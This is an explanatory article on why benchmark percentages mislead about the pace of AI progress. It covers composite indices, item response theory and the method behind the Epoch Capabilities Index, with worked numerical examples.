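# Item response theory and composite indices: putting AI benchmarks on one scale

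## Why can a benchmark percentage not show how fast AI is improving?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with answers or grading rules settled in advance. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it gets right. Benchmarks exist for mathematics, programming, office work and many other kinds of task, and their scores are much of the evidence on how quickly AI is improving. No single benchmark stays useful for long, so several organisations combine many of them into one number, called a composite index. Some simply take an average. Others use item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. How well any of these numbers measures the pace of progress depends on what kind of number it is, and even the plain percentage has problems.

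### Floor and ceiling

A model that can solve none of the tasks scores 0%, and so does a model far weaker than that one. At the top, a very good model and an even better one both get everything right. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that a benchmark can therefore tell models apart only while they are somewhere in the middle, and that models now improve too fast to stay there long. (On a multiple-choice test with four options the floor is about 25%, since blind guessing earns that much.)

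Some older results that Epoch AI has collected include scores near both the top and the bottom of the percentage scale. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, got 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American high-school competition. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released sixteen months later, got 82% and 3%. GPT-4 scored higher on the easy test and lower on the hard one, but when both scores are this close to zero, a two-point gap may only reflect luck on a question or so. Models released after GPT-4 could improve on its GSM8K score by at most eight points, while on OTIS Mock AIME there was enough room for GPT-5 to reach 91% in August 2025.

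A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI says this usually takes one to three years. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes tests that were meant to stay hard for years but saturated within months.

### FrontierMath from launch to saturation

FrontierMath is a good example because its makers meant it to last. Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI, using several hundred original problems by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns the answer. It gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

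When the benchmark appeared in November 2024, the best model solved less than 2% of it, as Scientific American reported. Within weeks, OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to 24%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. That result came from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI got 10% when it ran the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, so even the starting point of the curve is open to argument. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page gives possible reasons for such differences: OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, and it tested on a different selection of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

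Epoch AI's own runs then gave 19% for o4-mini in April 2025 and 27% for GPT-5 in August. In November, Epoch AI raised the limit on text per problem tenfold because more and more models were hitting it, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7%, close to the forecasters' median guess of 40%.

Epoch AI then changed the test itself. In May 2026 its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and in June it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of them. It corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, leaving 338. Under the old version a model could solve a faulty problem properly and still lose the point, so the real maximum score was below 100%. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the correction raised scores across the board and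 left the rankings broadly unchanged.

By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The benchmark had lasted 22 months. Epoch AI had already released a harder one, built from 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and scores on it start near zero again. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%.

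### Equal in points, unequal in log-odds

Even in the middle of the range, a benchmark percentage may not show the speed of progress, because equal gains in points can mean different reductions in failures. A model that goes from 50% to 55% cuts its failures by a tenth, while one that goes from 90% to 95% cuts them in half.

A common way to express that difference is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a score *p*. It is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit, so it stretches out both ends of the percentage scale.

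| Step | Gain in points | Log-odds before and after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | −3.89 to −3.18 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | −2.20 to −1.39 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 2.20 to 2.94 | 0.75 |

In log-odds, the step from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large as the step from 50% to 55%. Todd blames some of his low forecasts on not fully appreciating that, if progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Log-odds approximate this doubling rule at low scores. The rule fails at higher scores because a model at 60% cannot double its score.

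The value of a five-point gain depends on how the model is used. Someone who gives a model a hundred invoices a day and checks them all gets five more finished invoices wherever the gain falls on the scale, so percentage points are the right unit for that purpose. Someone who wants to leave the model unattended cares about failures, and will value a step from 90% to 95% far more than the same gain from a lower score, because it halves the failures. Neither way of valuing the gain measures how much more capable the model has become.

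The size of a gain also depends on which tasks the test includes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, took the 70 questions in the current version of CritPt, a physics benchmark, and removed 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. It scores models on the other 40. If a model solved all 30 of the removed questions and improved from 24 to 28 correct answers on the other 40, it would gain 10 percentage points on the short version and just under 6 on the full one. In log-odds, it would gain 0.44 on the short version and 0.36 on the full one. The same four additional correct answers therefore produce a different gain on each version, whichever unit is used.

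On FrontierMath, the apparent speed-up depends on the unit. If the best score is taken as 2% at launch, 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, it rose by about 3 percentage points a month over the first thirteen months and about 6 a month over the next nine, so the rate doubled. In log-odds, it rose by 0.27 a month and then by 0.35, a speed-up of less than a third. Starting from OpenAI's 24% instead would give a four- or fivefold speed-up in either unit. An unknown part of the later rise came from the corrected problems.

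### What a claim about speed requires

The usual terms for this come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts scales by how freely one can change the numbers without changing what they mean.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values is meaningful. For example, finishing places in a race tell us who came second, but not how many seconds behind the winner they were. A monotone transformation keeps the order but may stretch or squeeze the gaps, so applying one to an ordinal scale loses no information.

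On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero point is a convention. Celsius is an interval scale. If the temperatures on three successive days are 10, 20 and 25 °C, the first rise is twice the second. The same is true in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50, 68 and 77 degrees. But we can't say that 20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C, because in Fahrenheit 68 is not twice 50.

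A ratio scale also has a true zero. Weight is measured on a ratio scale, so a sack that is twice as heavy as another in kilograms is twice as heavy in pounds.

"AI improved faster this year than last year" compares two differences, so it requires at least an interval scale. "Models are twice as capable as a year ago" requires a ratio scale, as does any growth rate in per cent. Both statements are meaningless on an ordinal scale, which only ranks the models. For example, if models from three successive years have the values 1, 2 and 3, progress looks steady. Squaring the values gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the models in the same order but makes progress appear to accelerate. Taking square roots of the original values also keeps the order, but progress then appears to slow down.

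A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale for the number of tasks solved on one test, so 40% means twice as many tasks solved as 20%. As a measure of the underlying capability, it is ordinal at best, meaning that it can rank models but not show how far apart they are. It cannot even rank them at 0% or 100%, where models of different capability get the same score.

An estimated rate of change can depend heavily on which benchmarks are included, even when the ranking of the models barely changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the price of using AI models falls after adjusting for improvements in the models. This requires a capability scale with meaningful distances, which Zhu estimated from benchmark results. He then left out the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into the models' training data. The new ranking of the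 models agreed with the old one at 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the estimated price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline fall of 0.73.

### The simplest composite: an average

If one test saturates, an obvious remedy is to average several. The best-known current example is probably the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Its fifth version, from October 2026, averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). When this version launched, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

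An average of easy and hard tests stays informative for longer than a single test, because some of the tests are usually in their informative middle range. But an average of scores that stop at 100 also stops at 100, and long before that, each saturated test adds the same amount to every leading model's average. One of the nine tests, AA-Briefcase, has no natural ceiling because it uses Elo ratings, the system used in chess, based on comparisons between pairs of submissions. To fit the rating into the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, according to its methodology page. The best model's rating of 1,812 thus becomes about 66%. Artificial Analysis may move the range of ratings the formula covers as models progress.

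The weights are a second problem because they affect how fast progress appears to be. Suppose that over three years the best score on an easy test goes from 60% to 90% to 95%, and the best score on a hard test goes from 0% to 5% to 40%.

| Weight of easy and hard test | Index in years 1, 2 and 3 | Yearly gains | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 48, 73, 84 | 25, then 11 | Slowing down |
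| 50% and 50% | 30, 47.5, 67.5 | 17.5, then 20 | Nearly steady |
| 20% and 80% | 12, 22, 51 | 10, then 29 | Speeding up |

The scores are identical in all three rows, so we have no basis for choosing the weights unless we have an outside reason to care more about one kind of task.

Gaps between real models depend just as much on how the tests are weighted. In version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi is the best of the models that Artificial Analysis counts as open-weights, meaning that anyone can download their parameters or soon will be able to. It is 31 points behind on HLE-Diamond, a test of expert-level questions, but has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models work at a computer's command line. Weighting the tests differently could put the overall gap almost anywhere between those two results.

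The third problem is that the tests have to change. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in its index with new ones, and the top score dropped from 73 to 50, the technology news site The Decoder reported. In June it removed a test called IFBench because of saturation, and the top score was 60. By August Claude Opus 5 had reached 63. In September Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a science test, for the same reason. It had delayed updates to keep the index stable, but the models were improving too quickly. Then it released version 5, in which no test from the June version remained in the same form. Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Claude Opus 5, led that version with 58.

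The drop from 63 to 58 is not evidence of a decline, and a rise between versions would be no better evidence of progress. The switch to version 5 also widened the gap between the best open-weights model and the leader from 3 points to 12, so changing the tests can alter the distances between models as well as their scores. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that scores from different versions mix changes in the tests with changes in the models, and he keeps the two most recent versions separate in his own gallery of models. This is sound practice for comparing models released around the same time, but it splits a trend over several years into short curves with different zeros and units.

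Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5, meant to track capability over time "on one continuous scale". Epoch AI had already taken this approach in 2025, with a statistical model that gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. The public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a scale has no built-in maximum, and benchmarks can be added or dropped as long as enough models have been tested on both the old and the new ones. But it is still built from the same percentages. Can a statistical model turn them into a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, which an average cannot do?

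## How does item response theory place test-takers and questions on one scale?

Schools faced this problem long before AI developers did. Pupils sit different papers in different years, and 60% on a hard paper may reflect more ability than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory (IRT), in which "item" means a question, deals with this by giving every question and every test-taker a number on the same scale. The gap between a test-taker's number and a question's number determines the chance of a correct answer.

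The psychologist L. L. Thurstone produced an early illustration of the idea in 1925, using questions from the Binet-Simon intelligence test. For each question, he plotted the percentage of children at each age who answered it correctly. The curves rise with age, and the age at which a curve crosses 50% can serve as that question's difficulty. Thorpe and Favia (2012), in *Data Analysis Using Item Response Theory Methodology*, call this figure the method "in a nutshell". Thurstone already knew the children's ages, whereas IRT estimates the positions of the test-takers and the questions together, from only a table of right and wrong answers.

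### One difficulty per question

The simplest version comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who used it for reading tests and military tests and published it in 1960. Each test-taker has a capability *C* (psychometricians usually say ability) and each question has a difficulty *D*. The chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*C* − *D*)))

A test-taker whose capability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if capability is one unit above difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. The log-odds of success are *C* − *D*, where *C* is capability and *D* is difficulty.

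If we divide one person's odds of success on a question by another's, the question's difficulty cancels out. Someone who is one unit more capable has 2.7 times the odds of success on every question, easy or hard. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, regard it as his central contribution, since others had written down the formula before him.

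Suppose that three people answer four questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Number right | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | right | right | right | wrong | 3 | 1.29 |
| Sam | right | wrong | wrong | right | 2 | 0.00 |
| Tom | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 1 | −1.29 |
| **Number right** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| **Estimated difficulty** | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | | |

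The estimates are the values that make the observed answers most probable, with the average difficulty set to zero. One way to find them is to alternate between estimating capabilities and difficulties, starting with all four difficulties at zero. Ruth got three out of four, so her chance on each question should be 75%, which puts her capability at 1.10. The next step holds the three capabilities fixed and adjusts the difficulties. Two of the three people solved Q1, so its difficulty has to fall to about −0.83 for the formula to predict two correct answers. With the new difficulties, Ruth's capability moves to 1.27. After a few more rounds, the numbers stop changing.

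At that point the predicted totals match the real ones. Ruth has a 90% chance on each easy question and a 60% chance on each hard one, which adds up to three correct answers. Sam has a 71% chance on each easy question and a 29% chance on each hard one, which adds up to two.

Sam solved a hard question and missed an easy one, but the estimate of Sam's capability would be the same if Sam had done the reverse. Under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information in the responses about capability, as long as everyone answered the same questions.

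Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* lists the assumptions behind this method: a more capable person always has a better chance of answering correctly, one main trait drives the answers, and answers to different questions are independent once we know the person's capability. Questions that share material can easily break the last assumption. If five questions are about the same case, someone who misreads the case may get all five wrong, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends treating such a group as a single unit.

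### A fourth test-taker and two questions

Suppose Uma takes only Q3 and Q4, the two hard questions, and gets one right. Her score is 50%, the same as Sam's, but on harder questions. If we keep the difficulties from the table, the capability at which we would expect one correct answer out of two is 0.87, which puts her between Sam and Ruth. If she had taken Q1 and Q2 instead and got one right, her capability would be −0.87, below Sam's.

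Linking means placing test-takers on a common scale through questions they share, or tests on a common scale through test-takers they share. Uma never answered Q1 or Q2, but we can predict that she would have about an 85% chance of answering each correctly. We can predict this only because other people answered both Q1 and Q2 and the two questions she took. If nobody else had seen her two questions, we couldn't tell whether her 50% was impressive.

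If she had got both hard questions right, her capability would have no finite estimate, because a higher value would always fit her answers better. IRT software can still produce an estimate by applying a statistical correction or assuming where test-takers usually lie, but we would need to give her a harder question to learn how high her capability is.

### Slopes and guessing floors

The Rasch model assumes that all questions separate strong from weak test-takers equally well. Frederic Lord, who later had access to the huge databases of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, published a model without this restriction in 1952. The statistician Allan Birnbaum gave it its now usual form in four chapters of Lord and Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968). This two-parameter model adds a slope *α* for each question:

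*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A large *α* makes the curve steep, so a small increase in capability turns probable failure into probable success. With a small *α*, the curve is nearly flat. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that even some strong models then fail the question.

When questions have different slopes, their curves can cross, so which question is harder can depend on the test-taker's ability. Suppose one question has difficulty 0 and slope 0.5, and another has difficulty 0.5 and slope 2. A test-taker at −1 has a 38% chance of answering the first correctly and a 5% chance on the second. For a test-taker at 1, the chances are 62% and 73%, so the second question is easier despite its higher difficulty value. The number of correct answers is also no longer enough to estimate ability, because correct answers to questions with steeper slopes count for more.

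Psychometricians disagree about whether to let the slope vary between questions. Followers of Rasch throw out questions that don't fit a common slope, on the grounds that such questions measure something else. This keeps comparisons clean but discards data. Others, as Truong and Koyejo describe, think slopes differ in most tests and prefer to model the differences, which keeps the data but requires estimating twice as many question parameters.

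Multiple-choice questions need a further adjustment because guesses sometimes succeed. Birnbaum's three-parameter model gives each question a guessing floor, written here as *g*:

*P* = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

For a question with four options, the floor *g* might be 0.25. A test-taker whose capability equals the question's difficulty then has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, halfway between the floor and 100%, instead of 50%. Some studies add a fourth parameter, a ceiling below 100%, for questions that even excellent test-takers may get wrong because the question is vague or its answer key is faulty.

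### What the answers cannot settle

If a model has capability 2 and a question has difficulty 1 and slope 1, the model has a 73% chance of answering correctly. If we add 100 to both the capability and the difficulty, the gap between them is still 1, so the chance is still 73%. The chance also stays the same if we multiply the original capability and difficulty by ten and divide the slope by ten, which gives capability 20, difficulty 10 and slope 0.1.

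The same holds for every model and every question at once. No amount of data can tell us where zero is or how large a unit should be, because every choice predicts exactly the same answers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, therefore add two constraints to their two-parameter model, and so must anyone else who fits one. (The Rasch model needs only one, since fixing every slope at 1 has already fixed the unit.)

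Researchers often set the scale so that the test-takers' capabilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A capability of 2 then means two standard deviations above that group's average, so scores from studies with different groups aren't directly comparable. Researchers can instead use anchors, which are models or benchmarks whose values they choose and hold fixed. Fixing the capabilities of two models is enough to set the scale, as is fixing the difficulty and slope of one question.

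Because each scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, two tests fitted separately can be linked through models that took both. Suppose three models have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the first scale and 5, 7 and 9 on the second. Doubling a number on the first scale and adding 5 converts it to the second. The same rule converts every other model's capability and every question's difficulty, while slopes are halved. With real data, no such rule fits all the shared models exactly, so a standard method chooses the one that matches their average and spread.

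People often treat IRT scores as an interval scale because the model allows them only to be shifted and rescaled, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But other changes are ruled out only because the formula fixes the shape of the curve in advance. The theory of conjoint measurement deals with whether data can justify that choice.

### Why a question should be neither too easy nor too hard

A single question, like a whole benchmark, is most informative about models in the middle of its range. If a model has a 99% chance of solving a question, a correct answer adds almost nothing to what we already knew about its ability.

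IRT uses a quantity called information to measure how precisely a test estimates capability. In the two-parameter model, a question's information about a given test-taker is *α*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *α* is the question's slope and *P* is the test-taker's probability of answering correctly. Information is largest when *P* is 50%, which happens when the test-taker's capability equals the question's difficulty. Because the slope is squared, one question with slope 2 provides as much information at that point as four questions of the same difficulty with slope 1. A test's total information is the sum over its questions, and the standard error of the estimated capability is roughly one divided by the square root of that total.

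For questions with slope 1 and no guessing, this gives:

| Chance of success on each question | Information per question | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | about 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | about 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 2,525 |

A saturated benchmark, on which the best models score 99%, still measures them, but it would need 25 times as many questions to measure them as precisely as a benchmark on which they score 50%. Uma's two questions matched her ability exactly and gave 0.25 units of information each, but with only two questions, her standard error is 1.4, which is more than the distance between Sam and Ruth.

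Guessing makes a question less informative, because some correct answers are luck. With a 25% chance of guessing correctly, the information a question gives about a test-taker whose ability matches its difficulty falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

### What the method has done for language models

Much of the recent work began as a way to save money. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) report in *tinyBenchmarks* that running one model through HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, could cost over $10,000. They collected the answers of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and used three quarters of the models to estimate each question's parameters. They then selected 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. As with Uma, the question parameters stay fixed while a new model's capability is estimated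 from its answers to those 100 questions, and the formula then predicts its results on the rest. (Their version allows each model several capabilities instead of one.) The estimate of the full MMLU score was off by about 2 percentage points on average, even for models newer than those used in the fitting. This method is much cheaper than running the full benchmark, but the score it estimates is still a percentage and can't exceed 100.

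A fixed set of 100 questions will be too easy for some models and too hard for others. Adaptive testing uses the answers so far to try to choose the most informative next question. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 200 simulated test-takers. Adaptive testing matched the reliability of random selection with 53% fewer questions on average, and up to 86% fewer. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used the recorded answers of real models. On HellaSwag, a 5,600-question test of everyday inference, an average of 41 selected questions gave capability estimates that differed by 0.157 from those based on the whole test. With 100 random questions, the difference was 0.240, which is larger but still fairly small on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3.

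For tracking progress, it matters more whether IRT can compare models that answered different questions. Truong and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. They then scored a model on 50 questions and used the result to predict its answers to 50 others. IRT scored 0.78 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the plain average scored 0.5. This gap overstates IRT's advantage, because an average predicts the same chance of success on every question and would score about 0.5 however well it reflected the model's capability. In a more convincing test, the researchers gave models sets of 100 questions chosen to be easy or hard. The plain average was often far from the model's result on the full dataset, while the IRT estimates stayed close to it.

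*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) also finds in simulations that IRT recovers the truth where averages fail because systems answered different questions. But its simulated answers come from the two-parameter formula itself, the most favourable case possible for IRT.

Takayama and Shimizu tested linking on real data by combining MMLU results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM. Only 22 of the 6,544 model entries appeared in both, and the HELM results tended to give those 22 higher capability estimates. Much of the difference seems to come from the scoring. The leaderboard data recorded how much probability a model gave to the correct option, whereas HELM recorded only whether its answer was right. A model that gives the correct option a 60% probability therefore gets 0.6 in the leaderboard data and full marks in HELM. When they counted the most probable option as the model's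 answer, most of the gap in average scores disappeared. Shared models are therefore a good link only if they are tested and scored the same way in both datasets.

IRT can also give different capabilities to models with the same score on a test. Li and colleagues describe two models that both got 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, but received capabilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on the harder questions. Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a correct answer on a harder question being stronger evidence of high ability. The formulas don't quite support that, because the weight of an answer in the two-parameter model depends only on the slope, and a guessing floor reduces the credit for success on questions far above a model's level. But the harder questions in this example also had steeper slopes, which could account for the gap.

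It is debatable how much such differences matter. When Li and colleagues ranked the models by capability instead of percentage, between 23% and 31% of them moved by more than ten places, but that is a small move in a list of over 3,000. The capability rankings were somewhat more consistent. When the researchers split WinoGrande into random halves, the correlation between the rankings from the two halves was 0.943 with percentages and 0.981 with capabilities. On HellaSwag it rose only from 0.994 to 0.996.

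### How many models it takes

Estimating a question's parameters requires many test-takers, and there are far fewer language models than students. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the question parameters shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of language models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Truong and colleagues found that adding slopes and guessing floors did not improve on the Rasch model, probably because 172 language models were too few.

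*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to estimate four parameters for each of 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, based on answers from only 12 models. The hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had capabilities well above 3, which would mean that no question was a good match for the leading models. It is plausible that the questions were too easy for these models, since many of the benchmarks were close to saturation, but I would not rely on the exact numbers, because twelve right-or-wrong answers give very little information about four parameters.

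Zhou and colleagues also ranked the stronger models using only the 1,000 most informative questions. Agreement with rankings based on human preferences rose to 0.90, from 0.24 with all the questions, where 1 is perfect. These values are consistent with a ranking of only seven models, in which case 0.90 would mean that one of the 21 pairs of models is in the wrong order.

Slopes seem to be the most fragile part of the model. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted 159 IRT models to translated versions of the same benchmarks and found that difficulties agreed best across languages and slopes worst. In Takayama and Shimizu's data, 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions in MMLU had a slope of zero, so they did not help distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

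Estimates also become less accurate for newer models. Li and colleagues fitted the questions in ARC, a school science test, using results from 2,998 models released before May 2024, and then scored 322 later models. The average error in capability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that errors could grow if capabilities rise rapidly, and recommend refitting the questions regularly with newer models.

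Refitting requires a record of which questions each model answered correctly. Li and colleagues kept only models with an answer to every question, while Truong and colleagues allowed gaps but dropped questions that fewer than 30 models had attempted. Public leaderboards can supply such records because one organisation runs many models on the same questions. For results that span several years and many developers, usually only one percentage per model and benchmark is available. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks, as if each were a single question with partial credit.

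## How is the Epoch Capabilities Index calculated?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wrote the paper with DeepMind's funding, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch AI's own product. The researchers gathered 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark, or roughly seven scores per model. They dropped every model with three scores or fewer because the method estimates benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on several of them.

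Some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, which use the same set-up for every model. The rest came from outside sources, where set-ups often differ. If a model had several scores on one benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI used the highest. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a rebuild of the index by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, reports that Epoch AI still did this in August 2026. Using the highest score slightly favours models tested under many settings, because they get more chances at a lucky result.

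Developers may also publish only their most flattering scores. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether good or bad.

The data do not include release dates or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), so any rise in estimated capabilities over time is not built into the method.

### From scores to capabilities

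The method uses the two-parameter curve, with a whole benchmark in place of a question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, and *D* and *α* are the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

Ho and colleagues base this S-shaped curve on the assumption that a benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy. The curve smooths the corners where the line flattens at either end. It has no guessing floor and no ceiling below 100%, though they acknowledge that real benchmarks can have both.

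The model has 255 numbers: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. Two are fixed to set the scale, which leaves 253 to estimate. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, which predicts a score of 50% for every model on every benchmark. It then uses the least-squares method, adjusting the numbers to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A miss of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the sum and a miss of 20 points adds 0.04, so a few large misses can matter more than many small ones.

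The sum also includes a penalty that grows with the squares of the estimated numbers. This technique, called regularization, keeps estimates from becoming extreme when the scores provide little information about them. Ho and colleagues set the penalty's strength at 0.1.

The calculation takes a few seconds. When Ho and colleagues held back some of the scores and predicted them from the rest, the average squared error was 0.0098, so the predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

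### Two anchors and a change of units

The 2025 paper sets the zero and the unit of its scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

These raw capability units are awkward to read, so the public index uses different anchors: Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. In the paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw capability of 1.81, which is 0.84 below GPT-5. Those 0.84 units correspond to 20 ECI points, so one raw unit is about 24 points:

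ECI ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (*C* − 1.81)

The conversion is approximate because the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, uses GPT-5 at its "medium" reasoning setting as the upper anchor, whereas the paper's value is for "high". We can check the conversion against scores in Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* from September 2026, when the index had more data but still used the older method.

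| Model | Raw capability in the 2025 paper | Converted to ECI | ECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The differences are all below two points. The same factor converts the paper's estimate of how fast the best models improve from 0.55 raw units a year to about 13 ECI points a year. On the ECI scale, WinoGrande's difficulty is about 87.

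The ECI scale has an arbitrary zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but that depends on whether the assumed curve is correct.

Every update fits all the models and benchmarks together again with only the anchors fixed, so another model's ECI can change even if nobody has tested it since the last update. Epoch AI says these shifts are slight, and that it may also revisit the anchors. Trends over time are therefore best measured with values from a single release of the index.

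### Benchmarks with different slopes

A benchmark's slope determines how many ECI points a gain on it is worth. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. The middle three rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the other two are calculated from the formula.

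| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 95% |

An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI would see scores rise sharply one year and barely move the next, because the benchmark was almost saturated by then.

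The log-odds of a model's expected score are *α*(*C* − *D*). For the score to rise from 20% to 80%, the log-odds must rise from ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386 to +1.386, an increase of 2.77. Each ECI point adds *α* to the log-odds, so this increase takes 2.77/0.08, or about 35 points, on WeirdML and 2.77/0.21, or about 13 points, on ARC-AGI. At 13 points a year, the best models would cross that range in about one year on ARC-AGI and in more than two and a half years on WeirdML.

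If scores had no noise, two models with known capabilities would be enough to find a benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts GPT-5 nano at 138.8 and GPT-5 mini at 142.0, with FrontierMath scores of 8% and 19%. The log-odds rise by 0.99 over 3.15 points, which gives a slope of 0.31 and a difficulty of about 147. But this curve predicts a score of 75% for GPT-5, which is at 150 and scored 27%. A curve through GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 instead has a slope of 0.06 and a difficulty of about 168. No single curve of this kind passes through all three scores, so the method finds the best fit across all the models with a FrontierMath score, while also adjusting their capabilities to fit their results on other benchmarks.

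New benchmarks are especially hard to place because few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, since most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

### The Bayesian version

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI announced a new way of estimating capabilities, difficulties and slopes, without changing the formula for the expected score. Least squares gives one best value for each of these numbers, while the new Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values with a probability for each. It combines a likelihood, which describes how far actual scores tend to fall from the expected ones, with priors, which describe what values are plausible before the method uses any scores.

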